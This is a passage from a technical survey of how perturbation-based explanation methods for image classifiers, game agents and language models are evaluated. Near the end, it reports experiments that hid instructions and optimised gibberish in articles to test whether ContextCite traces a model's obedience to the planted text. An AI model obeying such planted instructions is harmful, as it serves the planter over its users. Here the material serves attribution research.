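Strange images can also change the prediction when most of the evidence is still visible. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) altered randomly chosen pixels by deleting them, blurring them or replacing them with an average colour. They show photographs whose content is still easy to see but whose predictions changed. When they altered the pixels that real attribution maps ranked highest, the new predictions included "jigsaw puzzle" and "fountain". These are selected examples, so we can't infer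 from them how often this happens.

Each of the usual replacements leaves the network with something to respond to:

| Replacement | What the network still receives |
|---|---|
| Black or another fixed colour | A patch of that colour with sharp edges |
| Average colour of the image or dataset | A flat patch, usually less conspicuous than black |
| Blur | The coarse colours and shapes of the hidden part |
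| Noise | Fine speckle that photographs rarely contain |
| Generated content | A plausible guess, which may restore the old evidence or add new evidence |

### Eleven replacements, many rankings

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They computed deletion and insertion scores for 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 network's predictions on ImageNet, using 11 replacements. Seven were colours or noise: zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour, the image's own mean colour, and two kinds of random noise. The other four shuffled pixels across the whole image, shuffled them within a small area, scrambled the magnitudes of the waves that add up to the image, or scrambled the phases of those waves.

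The ranking of explanation methods by deletion score changed greatly with the replacement, so someone who wanted a particular method to win could choose a replacement that favours it. Ranking the methods by insertion score minus deletion score, which other researchers had proposed as a more stable measure, also gave results that depended on the replacement.

Insertion alone gave a much more stable ranking on ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. At each step of both tests, they measured the distance between the network's representations of the altered image and its nearest neighbour in the training data. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images fairly close to the training data.

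The difference follows from where the tests start. In deletion, most of the area accumulates early, while much of the photograph is still visible. In the head-first test on the dog photograph, the first of the three steps contributes 61 per cent of the area. In insertion, the target score can rise while much of the image is still artificial. Picard and colleagues infer that insertion mostly gives high scores to maps that quickly make the image look normal to the network, whichever replacement the test starts from. On a vision transformer, tested with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations, insertion was slightly unstable too.

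They also gave the ResNet images that contained only a replacement value. Nothing in these images should have favored one class over another, yet the network confidently predicted a class for most of the replacements. An image that looks empty to people may therefore still push the network's prediction toward a particular class.

None of the 11 replacements both removed information well and kept the images close to the training data. Picard and colleagues propose computing a replacement for each network instead. They start with an image that has the dataset's average frequency content and adjust its phase to bring the activations entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. The resulting images differ greatly between networks. These computed replacements gave a better trade-off than the fixed ones, removing more information while staying closer to the training data.

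That result is partly due to the method's design, because the method pushes the activations towards zero and both measures depend on the network's own activations and outputs. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may also miss the best image. A better trade-off does not establish that the resulting ranking of explanation methods is more accurate.

### The order can reverse in a linear model

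Strange behaviour on strange images cannot be the whole cause of the disagreement, because rankings can reverse even in a linear model, which follows the same formula everywhere. Take a model with weights (−3, −1) and no constant term, and the input (−0.1, −2). Its output is 0.3 + 2.0 = 2.3. We can replace a feature with zero, or add random noise between 0 and 1, which has a mean of 0.5:

| Replacement | Fall from changing feature 1 | Fall from changing feature 2 | Deletion score, feature 1 first | Deletion score, feature 2 first |
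|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.575 | 0.725 |
| Added noise (average) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.55 |

A lower deletion score is better, so a map that ranks feature 2 first does better when features are set to zero, and the opposite map does better when noise is added. Setting a feature to zero removes its contribution, which is its weight times its value. Adding noise moves the feature by the same average amount whatever its value, so only the weight matters.

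Picard and colleagues derive the two rules for linear models in general. When the hidden part is replaced with zeros, occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input all produce the best possible order. When noise is added instead, they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do. However, their proof for noise sorts the weights from largest to smallest, which in the example would put −1 before −3 and give the worse score. The gradient gives the better order here only if the map ranks weights by absolute size. Even so, the best order depends on different quantities under the two replacements, and making the altered inputs more realistic would not change that.

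### Marginal and conditional replacement in SHAP

For tabular data, SHAP usually fills hidden features with values from other records and averages the results. *Marginal* replacement draws those values without regard to the visible features. *Conditional* replacement draws them only from records that match the visible features.

Suppose half the applicants in a lender's data have a permanent job, and exactly those applicants also have a pension. One model approves anyone with a permanent job. Another requires both the job and the pension. The two models agree on every applicant in the data, because nobody has one without the other. For an applicant with both, the Shapley values are:

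| Model | Marginal: job | Marginal: pension | Conditional: job | Conditional: pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a job | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Requires a job and a pension | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Marginal replacement shows that the first model ignores pensions, but it does this by testing the models on applicants who have a job but no pension, or the reverse, and the data contains no such people. Conditional replacement avoids those applicants. But because applicants in the data have a pension exactly when they have a job, this method gives the pension half the credit in a model that never uses it.

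Marginal replacement is therefore better for finding which inputs the model's formula uses, while conditional replacement is better for finding which facts about an applicant predict the model's output. Conditional replacement is also harder to compute. With many features, few or no records match the visible values exactly, so one has to estimate the likely hidden values.

### Retraining the network

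If masked images are unfamiliar to the network, one remedy is to train it on them. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy is evidence for the method, because the removed pixels apparently contained information that the new network could not get from the rest of the image.

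*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks of ROAR. It needs a separate network for every explanation method, so comparing methods takes a lot of computation. The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the class. If a method always removes a dog-shaped area from photographs of dogs, the new network can learn to recognise that shape. Its accuracy then stays high, which makes the method look worse than it is.

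Another problem is that ROAR tests a different network from the one that needs explaining. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, a faithful map highlights the snow. If we remove the snow and retrain, the new network may learn to use the animals instead and remain accurate, so ROAR would give the faithful map a poor score. ROAR tests whether the removed pixels contained information that the remaining pixels can't supply. That is a reasonable question about the data, but answering it doesn't explain the original network's prediction.

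*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduces ROAD (Remove and Debias), which avoids the computation needed for retraining. ROAD fills each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, which reduces the leak by making the outline of the removed area harder to detect. The original network then scores the altered image. However, averaging the neighbours can preserve the evidence that the test is supposed to remove, as when a hidden patch of snow surrounded by visible snow stays white.

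F-Fidelity is a compromise between retraining the network and using the original one. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune the network once on inputs with random parts removed. Because the removal is random, it can't reveal which explanation method is being tested, and they use the same fine-tuned network for every method. They then test each explanation by removing a random portion of its top-ranked units, never removing a larger share of the input than they did during fine-tuning.

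To test whether this gives the right ranking, they created explanations with a known order. They took maps from an established method and replaced more and more of each map with noise, in six steps from none to all. A good measure should rank the noisier maps lower. The table shows how well each measure recovered that order when it removed the top-ranked pixels, where 1 means exactly right and −1 means exactly reversed. R-Fidelity, an earlier measure, also removes a random portion of the top-ranked units but does not fine-tune the network.

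| Dataset and starting map | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR almost completely reversed the order in one case, so retraining can make the results worse than plain removal. F-Fidelity did best overall, but R-Fidelity matched it in three of the four cases. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from removing less of the image, and fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. All four measures recovered the correct order when they removed the low-ranked pixels instead.

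This is stronger evidence than a test of whether the altered images look realistic, because it checks the measures against a ranking known in advance. But telling a map from a noisier copy of itself is easier than deciding between two explanation methods. The fine-tuned network also differs slightly from the original and may have learned to rely on evidence that the original ignored.

Fine-tuning isn't always worth the effort. On two text datasets, plain removal recovered the order almost perfectly without it. Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler measures when a model stays accurate with parts of its input missing, and they suggest checking this first by measuring how quickly accuracy falls as more of the input is masked.

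### Generated content

A generative model can fill the hidden part with something realistic, much as conditional replacement does for tabular data. Picard and colleagues object that this may restore the evidence the test removed. If a network relies on snow and the test removes some of it, the generative model will probably fill the gap with more snow. If the test removes the animal, the generative model may put snow there too, which adds evidence. In the dog photograph, it could generate a new head based on the visible body. The score might then return to 0.95, and the original head would seem not to matter.

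When a generative model fills in the hidden part, the test score depends on that model as well as the network under test. Picard and colleagues show a case where one map selected scattered random pixels and another selected a structured area. The generative model reconstructed similar content for both, so the two maps got the same deletion score.

FUD, the method in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, tries to prevent this. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually turning noise into a picture:

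1. Keep the pixels that the map ranks highest and replace the rest with noise.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step, restoring the kept pixels exactly after each step.
3. During the last 5 per cent of the steps, also push the generated pixels away from the predicted class, using the gradient of the network under test.
4. Record the network's confidence in the original class, and repeat with fewer pixels kept.

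A higher FUD score is better because it means the kept pixels maintain the prediction for longer. The gradient is introduced late because it is unreliable while the image is still mostly noise.

Zhu and colleagues tested FUD on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 11 explanation methods. They used a detector to separate the altered images from ordinary photographs. A detector score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

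| Measure that produced the images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 |
| Infidelity | 0.780 | 0.818 |
| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 |

FUD's images were the hardest to detect, although ROAD, which doesn't use a generative model, came close on ResNet-50. FUD takes about four seconds per image at the setting used in the experiments, while filling pixels with black is almost instant.

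The network's confidence also fell more steadily under FUD. On a measure of how consistently confidence declined, where 1 means it fell at every step, Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 scored 0.22 with ordinary deletion and 0.69 with FUD. A steadier decline is easier to interpret, but it is not evidence that the map is faithful.

A more serious problem with removal is that the replacement may restore what was hidden. When FUD hid half the pixels according to an Integrated Gradients map, the reconstructed images scored 0.948 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. Zhu and colleagues count this as a strength, and say that with at least half the pixels kept, the results are almost indistinguishable from the original photographs. But if the hidden content has come back, the test has hardly removed anything. A map that scatters its top pixels across the photograph may let the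 diffusion model rebuild the whole image, whether or not those pixels mattered to the network.

This might explain some of the changes in ranking. Integrated Gradients came seventh of 11 on insertion but third on FUD, while the method with the best insertion score came tenth on FUD. Zhu and colleagues take these changes as a sign that FUD identifies the more trustworthy methods. But no correct order is known, so the changes could equally come from the diffusion model. The 11 maps did not include a random one, which would have been a useful check because FUD should give it a low score even when its scattered pixels are enough to rebuild the photograph.

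Steering the diffusion model away from the predicted class may stop it from adding new evidence for that class, but it can also lower the network's confidence through small changes that have little to do with what was hidden. Zhu and colleagues give this risk as one reason for not running the reverse test, which keeps only the unimportant pixels.

### Painting in another class

Cohen and colleagues use a generative model to try to change the prediction to a specific class. If a network's first choice for a photograph is "dog" and its second is "cat", they use Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to repaint the map's top-ranked patches with the prompt "cat". The map scores points only if the network's answer changes to "cat". A change to "jigsaw puzzle" doesn't count, which excludes many of the accidental changes that black patches cause.

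They repeat this for 10 to 50 per cent of the image. Above 50 per cent, Stable Diffusion often adds a second object. They also leave out classes it can't draw reliably, so the test covers only part of ImageNet.

Each success gets a weight between 0 and 1. To compute it, the explanation method being tested makes a map for "cat" on the repainted image. The weight is the share of the map's top-ranked area that lies either in the repainted patches or where the method had already found evidence for "cat". This weight is meant to confirm that the repainting caused the change, but it depends on the method being tested, so a method could get a high weight by highlighting the same wrong places twice.

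The test separated real maps from random ones better than deletion, blurring or an average colour did. In a user study, its rankings also matched people's preferences more closely, though that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

The main objection is that painting a convincing cat can change the prediction even if the area had little to do with "dog". A cat fits on a large, connected patch of lawn but may not fit on scattered patches of the dog's face. The test may therefore favour compact maps because they are easier to paint on.

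### Changing every pixel slightly

*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) replaces removal with an *adversarial* change, a tiny alteration chosen to mislead the network. Every pixel value goes up or down by 1 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, in whichever direction should worsen the prediction according to the gradient. People would hardly notice this, but it usually changes the network's answer. The test then undoes the alteration pixel by pixel, starting with those the map ranks highest. A map scores better the sooner the original prediction recovers.

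They tried this on three datasets with five convolutional networks each, 15 combinations in all. They compared 14 explanation methods with a random map, which should come last, and an edge detector, which should come second to last:

| Measure | Random map last | Edge detector second to last |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Insertion into black | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Insertion into blur | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
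| Adversarial change | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

On average, the random map even scored slightly better than Grad-CAM on deletion, 0.302 against 0.310. The adversarial test also ranked the methods somewhat more consistently across the 15 combinations. Its average rank correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.24 for deletion and 0.43 for insertion into blur.

Passing these checks is an advantage, but the test favours gradient-based methods because the gradient both determines the alteration and predicts which pixels will help most when it is undone. As expected, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient took the first two places on all three datasets. In the linear example, undoing a change of size ε restores 3ε for the first feature and ε for the second, so the map that ranks feature 1 first scores better, even though feature 2 contributes far more to the output.

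A small change in pixel values does not guarantee a normal input either. Nieradzik and colleagues point out that the distribution of colours hardly changes, but an image altered to fool the network may still be unusual in ways that affect its output. They also acknowledge that the test fails when a prediction depends on something being absent, because there is no region to alter.

SmoothGrad ranks higher on the adversarial test than on the repainting test. Nieradzik and colleagues find it best in almost every combination on the first, while Cohen and colleagues rank Grad-CAM or another method, FullGrad, above it for convolutional networks on the second. A likely reason is that the adversarial test measures sensitivity to tiny changes, which SmoothGrad estimates directly, while the repainting test needs an area large enough to hold a different object. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's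 scattered maps do well on ordinary tests because they produce off-distribution images, but that cannot easily explain its success when every pixel changes by only 1.

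## Do perturbation explanations pass sanity checks?

The best-known sanity checks damage the network and keep the image fixed, whereas most of the tests described so far alter the image. If an attribution map stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned, the map can't be explaining what the network learned. Nobody needs to know the correct map to run this kind of test.

### Randomising weights and labels

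Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and makes a new map at each stage. A variant randomises a single layer and leaves the others trained.

The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains another network of the same design on the shuffled data. This network can only memorise the labels. In the experiments, such networks reached over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The test compares the two networks' maps for the same images. If a map for a CT scan stays the same when the network has learned random diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

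Three measures of similarity are common, and a low value means that the map has changed:

- *Spearman rank correlation* compares the order of the pixels. Adebayo and colleagues computed it both with the signs of the scores and with absolute values.
- The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches at the same position in both maps.
- *HOG correlation* records the directions of edges in each small cell of a map (a histogram of oriented gradients) and correlates the two records.

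"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested mostly gradient methods. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced maps that barely changed even when every layer was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input passed only when the signs of their values were counted. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. The correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of layers were randomised.

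### Why perturbation methods usually pass

Occlusion, RISE and SHAP compute their maps from the network's scores for masked images. Randomizing the weights changes these scores, so it nearly always changes the map. The image affects the map almost only through the scores, whereas Guided Backpropagation appears to partly reconstruct the image regardless of the weights.

Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. The example below compares occlusion with a useless method that reverses the sign of every occlusion score, before and after randomising the network behind the dog photograph. The scores for the random network are invented.

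| Map | Head | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, trained network | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Occlusion, random network | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Reversed occlusion, trained network | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Reversed occlusion, random network | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.12 |

The sanity check doesn't distinguish the two methods. The rank correlation between the trained and random networks' maps is −0.5 for both, and the two correlations would be equal with any other numbers, because reversing both rankings doesn't change how well they agree. Yet the reversed map ranks the grass first and the head last, and its deletion score is 0.742, much worse than the 0.475 for the correct order.

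### Five methods on four Atari games

A perturbation method can still fail if its formula discards whatever changed in the network. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) found a case of this in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. Two papers from 2020 had already tested perturbation methods, although Huber, Limmer and André believed theirs was the first sanity check of several. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* reported that its own masking method passed weight randomisation, and the other paper, discussed below, tested three perturbation methods in an appendix.

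The networks were agents that play Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. For each possible action, an agent computes a *Q-value*, its estimate of the future reward from taking that action in the current state of the game. Huber and colleagues tested occlusion, RISE, LIME and two methods designed for agents. Noise Sensitivity blurs a small circle of the screen and measures how much all the Q-values change. SARFA identifies regions that affect the chosen action in particular. They used 1,000 states from each game and randomised the weights from the output layer down.

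Most of the methods passed, with results comparable to those of the best gradient methods in earlier studies. Noise Sensitivity was the main exception, because its maps hardly depended on the weights of the output layer. It scores a blurred circle by

S = ½ × Σ (q_a(original) − q_a(blurred))², summed over all actions a

Huber and colleagues first replaced the blur with black, which made little difference. They then kept the blur but scored only the action the agent chose, as occlusion does, and the maps became far more dependent on the output layer. Their explanation is that the original formula measures general disturbance of the outputs rather than a change in the decision.

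A short calculation supports this. Suppose blurring changes the last hidden layer by Δh. If the output weights are random, with mean zero and variance s², the expected sum of squared changes over m actions is m × s² × |Δh|². On average, the random network's map therefore shows how strongly each circle disturbs the hidden layer, which is still trained. If the original map mostly showed that too, the two maps would look alike. The score for a single action depends instead on that action's own weights and can be positive or negative.

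LIME passed on rank correlation and SSIM, but its maps looked almost unchanged on HOG correlation. The HOG result is probably weak evidence about whether LIME depends on the network, because HOG correlation measures edges. LIME divides a given screen into the same superpixels for the trained and the random network and gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so the maps have hard edges in the same places even when the scores are completely different.

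The same study also computed insertion scores, with random maps as a control. It filled the hidden pixels with either black or random values, and tracked either the Q-value or the *advantage*, which is how much higher the chosen action's value is than the state's general value. Across four games, this gave 16 comparisons for each method. The table shows in how many of these the method's average score was lower than that of the random maps. The LIME figures use one of the three ways of making superpixels that the study tried.

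| Method | Below random, black fill | Below random, random fill |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| LIME | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Occlusion | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| SARFA | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Some of these losses are too small to matter. On Space Invaders, for example, LIME scored 0.87 for advantage and the random maps 0.89, with standard deviations around 4. Others are harder to dismiss. For Q-values in Pac-Man, occlusion scored 0.54 and the random maps 0.85. The methods had also been tuned to do well on this measure. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings on a small set of states and chose among them by insertion score.

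The replacement value explains much of the pattern. Occlusion used black squares and did well when the test also used black. No setting worked well for both the black and random fills. Grey squares raised occlusion's Pac-Man score on the random fill from 0.54 to 2.98, but lowered its results on the black fill to about the level of the random maps.

No method was best in every test. With the black fill, SARFA was best for advantage in three of the four games, while occlusion was best for Q-values in Pac-Man and Frostbite. LIME did best on most measures in Breakout. One reason the results differ is that the on-screen points display is a good guide to how well the game is going but not to which move to make. All the other methods regularly highlighted the display, but SARFA never did in the maps the researchers examined.

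SARFA passed the sanity check but scored worse than random maps in half of the insertion comparisons. The sanity check could not have predicted this, because it only tests whether a map changes when the network changes.

### Randomising only the last layer

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, randomised only the last layer of a network and computed the rank correlation between the explanation maps from before and after. They also report insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet, which use random values as replacements and aren't scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Leave-one-out occludes one unit at a time. Greedy-AS, their own method, searches for the features where tiny changes most easily alter the prediction.

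| Method | Correlation after randomising | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.49 | 63.9 | 290.1 |
| Gradient | 0.30 | 86.2 | 276.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 109.9 | 256.5 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.18 | 183.7 | 219.5 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 0.17 | 136.0 | 615.1 |
| SHAP | 0.11 | 28.1 | 143.3 |
| Random map | not reported | 31.7 | 314.8 |

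Hsieh and colleagues conclude from the 0.18 that Greedy-AS passes. The other columns don't support reading this one as a ranking of faithfulness, which would put SHAP first and leave-one-out last. Leave-one-out beat the random map on both insertion and deletion, while SHAP did slightly worse than random on insertion and Meaningful Perturbation did much worse than random on deletion.

SHAP's low correlation may be partly sampling noise. If two runs of a method on the *same* network correlate at only r, a true correlation of 0.49 between two networks would appear as roughly 0.49 × r. With r = 0.22, that is 0.11. Nobody reported r for this test, but a related result suggests that SHAP's maps were less stable than those of leave-one-out. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, small changes to the image left 48 per cent of SHAP's top-ranked pixels in place, compared with 69 per cent for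 leave-one-out. Explaining the same network twice would be an easy control for any method that samples.

The 0.49 for leave-one-out may also be an artifact of the replacement value. Hsieh and colleagues used zero, and they prove that many methods give a score of zero to any feature that already equals the replacement value, however important it is. In an image of a white digit on a black background, most pixels would therefore score zero in both networks, which can raise the correlation if the comparison ignores signs. Hsieh and colleagues don't name the dataset or say how they treated signs in this test, so this is only a possibility.

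### Noise and surviving activations

Guided Backpropagation does badly on sanity checks that randomize the network's weights. But in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the top-ranked patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that Guided Backpropagation's maps predicted the fall in the network's output much better than the plain gradient did.

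The first is that similarity measures reward noise. One factor in the formula for SSIM, for patches A and B at the same position in two maps, is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero. A method that outputs noise, such as a random number generator, would therefore appear highly sensitive to the weights and score very well. Gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which helps them pass.

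The second reason is that randomising from the output down leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers, which are still trained, don't respond to a patch of lake, no random layer above them can either, so a faithful map should give the lake a low score both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups with the same number of activations feed into a neuron with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues prove that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3 per cent of the time.

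Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In a ResNet-34, randomising one late layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the original scores. Since the network still behaved much as before, a faithful map should have stayed similar too. A method could do better on the sanity check only by becoming less faithful, for instance by adding noise.

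The argument relies partly on occlusion tests, which have the problems discussed in the previous section and which Binder and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. But the points about noise and surviving activations don't depend on those tests. Binder and colleagues still accept the original idea that a map should respond to the weights. They recommend using the sanity check for a yes-or-no answer and never to rank the methods that pass.

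### Two repairs

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two modified tests. They randomise the network from the input upwards or all at once to stop trained features from surviving in the lower layers.

Smooth MPRT (Model Parameter Randomisation Test) deals with noise by averaging each method's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. As expected, this made the gradient methods look less sensitive to the weights but hardly changed the result for Guided Backpropagation. The improvement was modest, with the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrinking from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

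Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random:

score = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

The complexity ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores. If 90 per cent of a map's pixels fall in one bin and 10 per cent in another, the entropy is 0.33. If the random network's map spreads its pixels evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the score is about 3.3. A positive score counts in the method's favour.

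This avoids rewarding a method just because its maps are noisy before and after randomisation. But a histogram records only how many pixels have each score, not where they are. If the map highlights the dog before randomisation and an equally large patch of grass afterwards, the entropy stays the same and the method scores zero, even though the map has changed completely. For the same reason, a method that assigns every score to the wrong pixel would do as well as the correct one.

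Hedström and colleagues compared ten explanation methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was best on all four. Even when the network had entirely random weights, no method produced maps as disordered as random ones. They conclude that all the methods underperform in absolute terms. That seems too harsh, because a network with random weights still computes a definite function of the image, and a faithful map of that function need not look like noise.

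### Planted features

A faithful map of a random network may highlight the right object. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that an MNIST image is blank except for a digit, so a random network can respond only to the digit, which a trained network also uses. Similar maps for the two networks may therefore both be correct.

They built tasks where the two maps ought to differ and where they knew which part of the image the trained network had to use. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. Both were 99 per cent accurate. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a fixed group of five classes.

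On these tasks, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for random networks. Guided Backpropagation's earlier failure may therefore have been partly due to the choice of images. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the sanity check, done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

Planted features test more than randomisation does, because a reversed or misplaced map would fail. One example for LIME is the husky classifier that relied on snow. But we can only be as sure of the result as we are that the network relies on the planted feature. The network for the shape task was highly accurate, so it almost certainly used the shape, but the network for paired photographs was only about 77 per cent accurate and might have used the wrong photograph in some cases. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps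 by eye, from examples, and tested only the two gradient methods.

Results can also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four gradient methods on three networks that locate objects. On a visual checklist of how much the maps changed, all four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, while on Faster R-CNN two scored 5 and two scored 1. The sample was only 15 detections. One cause of the differences is that EfficientDet-D0 doesn't contain the components that Guided Backpropagation modifies, so on that network the method is the plain gradient. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, report that results for images don't carry over directly to text.

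### What a pass and a fail justify

If a method passes the sanity checks, we can rule out one serious defect, that its map ignores the network. Passing doesn't justify trusting the map or preferring it to another that also passed. Small changes can even make a failing method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changed two existing methods that had failed so that they compared the gradients for all the classes instead of using only the predicted class's gradient, and reported that both then passed.

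Failing a sanity check is more informative than passing one, but a failure isn't enough by itself to discard the method. The similarity score may be high because both explanations share something fixed, such as LIME's superpixels, or because the damaged network still behaves much like the original.

The second possibility is easy to check with perturbation methods, because they already record the network's scores for masked images. If those scores barely changed when the weights did, the map should stay the same. If the scores changed substantially but the map did not, the formula is discarding information about the network. Noise Sensitivity had this fault, and scoring only the chosen action largely fixed it.

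## How are perturbation explanations made and tested for language models?

A language model has vastly more possible outputs than a game-playing agent, since it writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An explanation therefore has to concern one particular response, and the usual target score is the log-probability of the response the model has already given:

v(S) = log p(R | S, Q) = Σ log p(r_i | S, Q, r₁ … r_{i−1})

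R is the response, with tokens r_i, Q is the question, and S is the part of the context that is still visible. Running the model once on the shortened context followed by the original response gives every probability in the sum, without generating new text. Each fall of 0.69 in v halves the probability of the response.

The units can be words, sentences or whole retrieved documents. Words give the most detailed explanation, but deleting them often breaks the grammar. Deleting whole sentences avoids that, but it can change what the remaining sentences mean. If a text says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York and that he sometimes visits San Francisco, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

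### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ask which parts of the context caused a model to write a given statement, whereas citations usually show which parts support it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, nothing in the context supports the statement, but the misread sentence still caused it.

ContextCite has five steps:

1. Split the context into sentences.
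2. Draw 32 random masks that show each sentence with probability one half, and delete the hidden sentences.
3. Run the model on each shortened context to get the probability p of the original response.
4. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas p has to stay between 0 and 1.
5. Fit a linear surrogate with Lasso. The coefficients are the sentences' scores.

This is essentially LIME with every mask weighted equally. In one example, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression could not estimate 98 coefficients from 32 results, but Lasso can if only a few of the sentences matter. In theory, the number of masks needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say the method takes 32 times as much compute as generating the response. The same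 runs can be used to explain any statement in the response.

They test the scores in two ways, which *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) also lists as existing measures for this task. The *top-k log-probability drop* is the fall in v after deleting the k highest-scoring sentences. The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) is the rank correlation, across several random masks, between the summed scores of the visible sentences and the actual probabilities. It is similar to the faithfulness correlation described earlier, but uses ranks instead of values.

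ContextCite with 32 masks matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and textual similarity on two question-answering datasets and one dataset of news summaries. The LDS comparison somewhat favours ContextCite, because ContextCite fits its scores to random masks and LDS also tests them on random masks. ContextCite's LDS was lower when the units were single words instead of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because a statement can depend on many words, and words depend on each other more than sentences do.

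Planted instructions provide a more independent test, because the experimenters know what caused the response. They hid instructions in articles and kept the cases where the model obeyed. With Llama-3-8B, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of 91 such cases. With the smaller Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90 per cent of 20 handwritten instructions and 85 per cent of 22 strings of optimised gibberish.

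In one miss, the instruction only made the model add a wrong detail about "10-ball" pool to an otherwise ordinary answer, so most of the answer did come from the article. In another, the gibberish was supposed to make the model refuse to summarise an article, but ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused without the gibberish, so ContextCite was probably right and the experimenters' label wrong.

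### Two sentences that say the same thing

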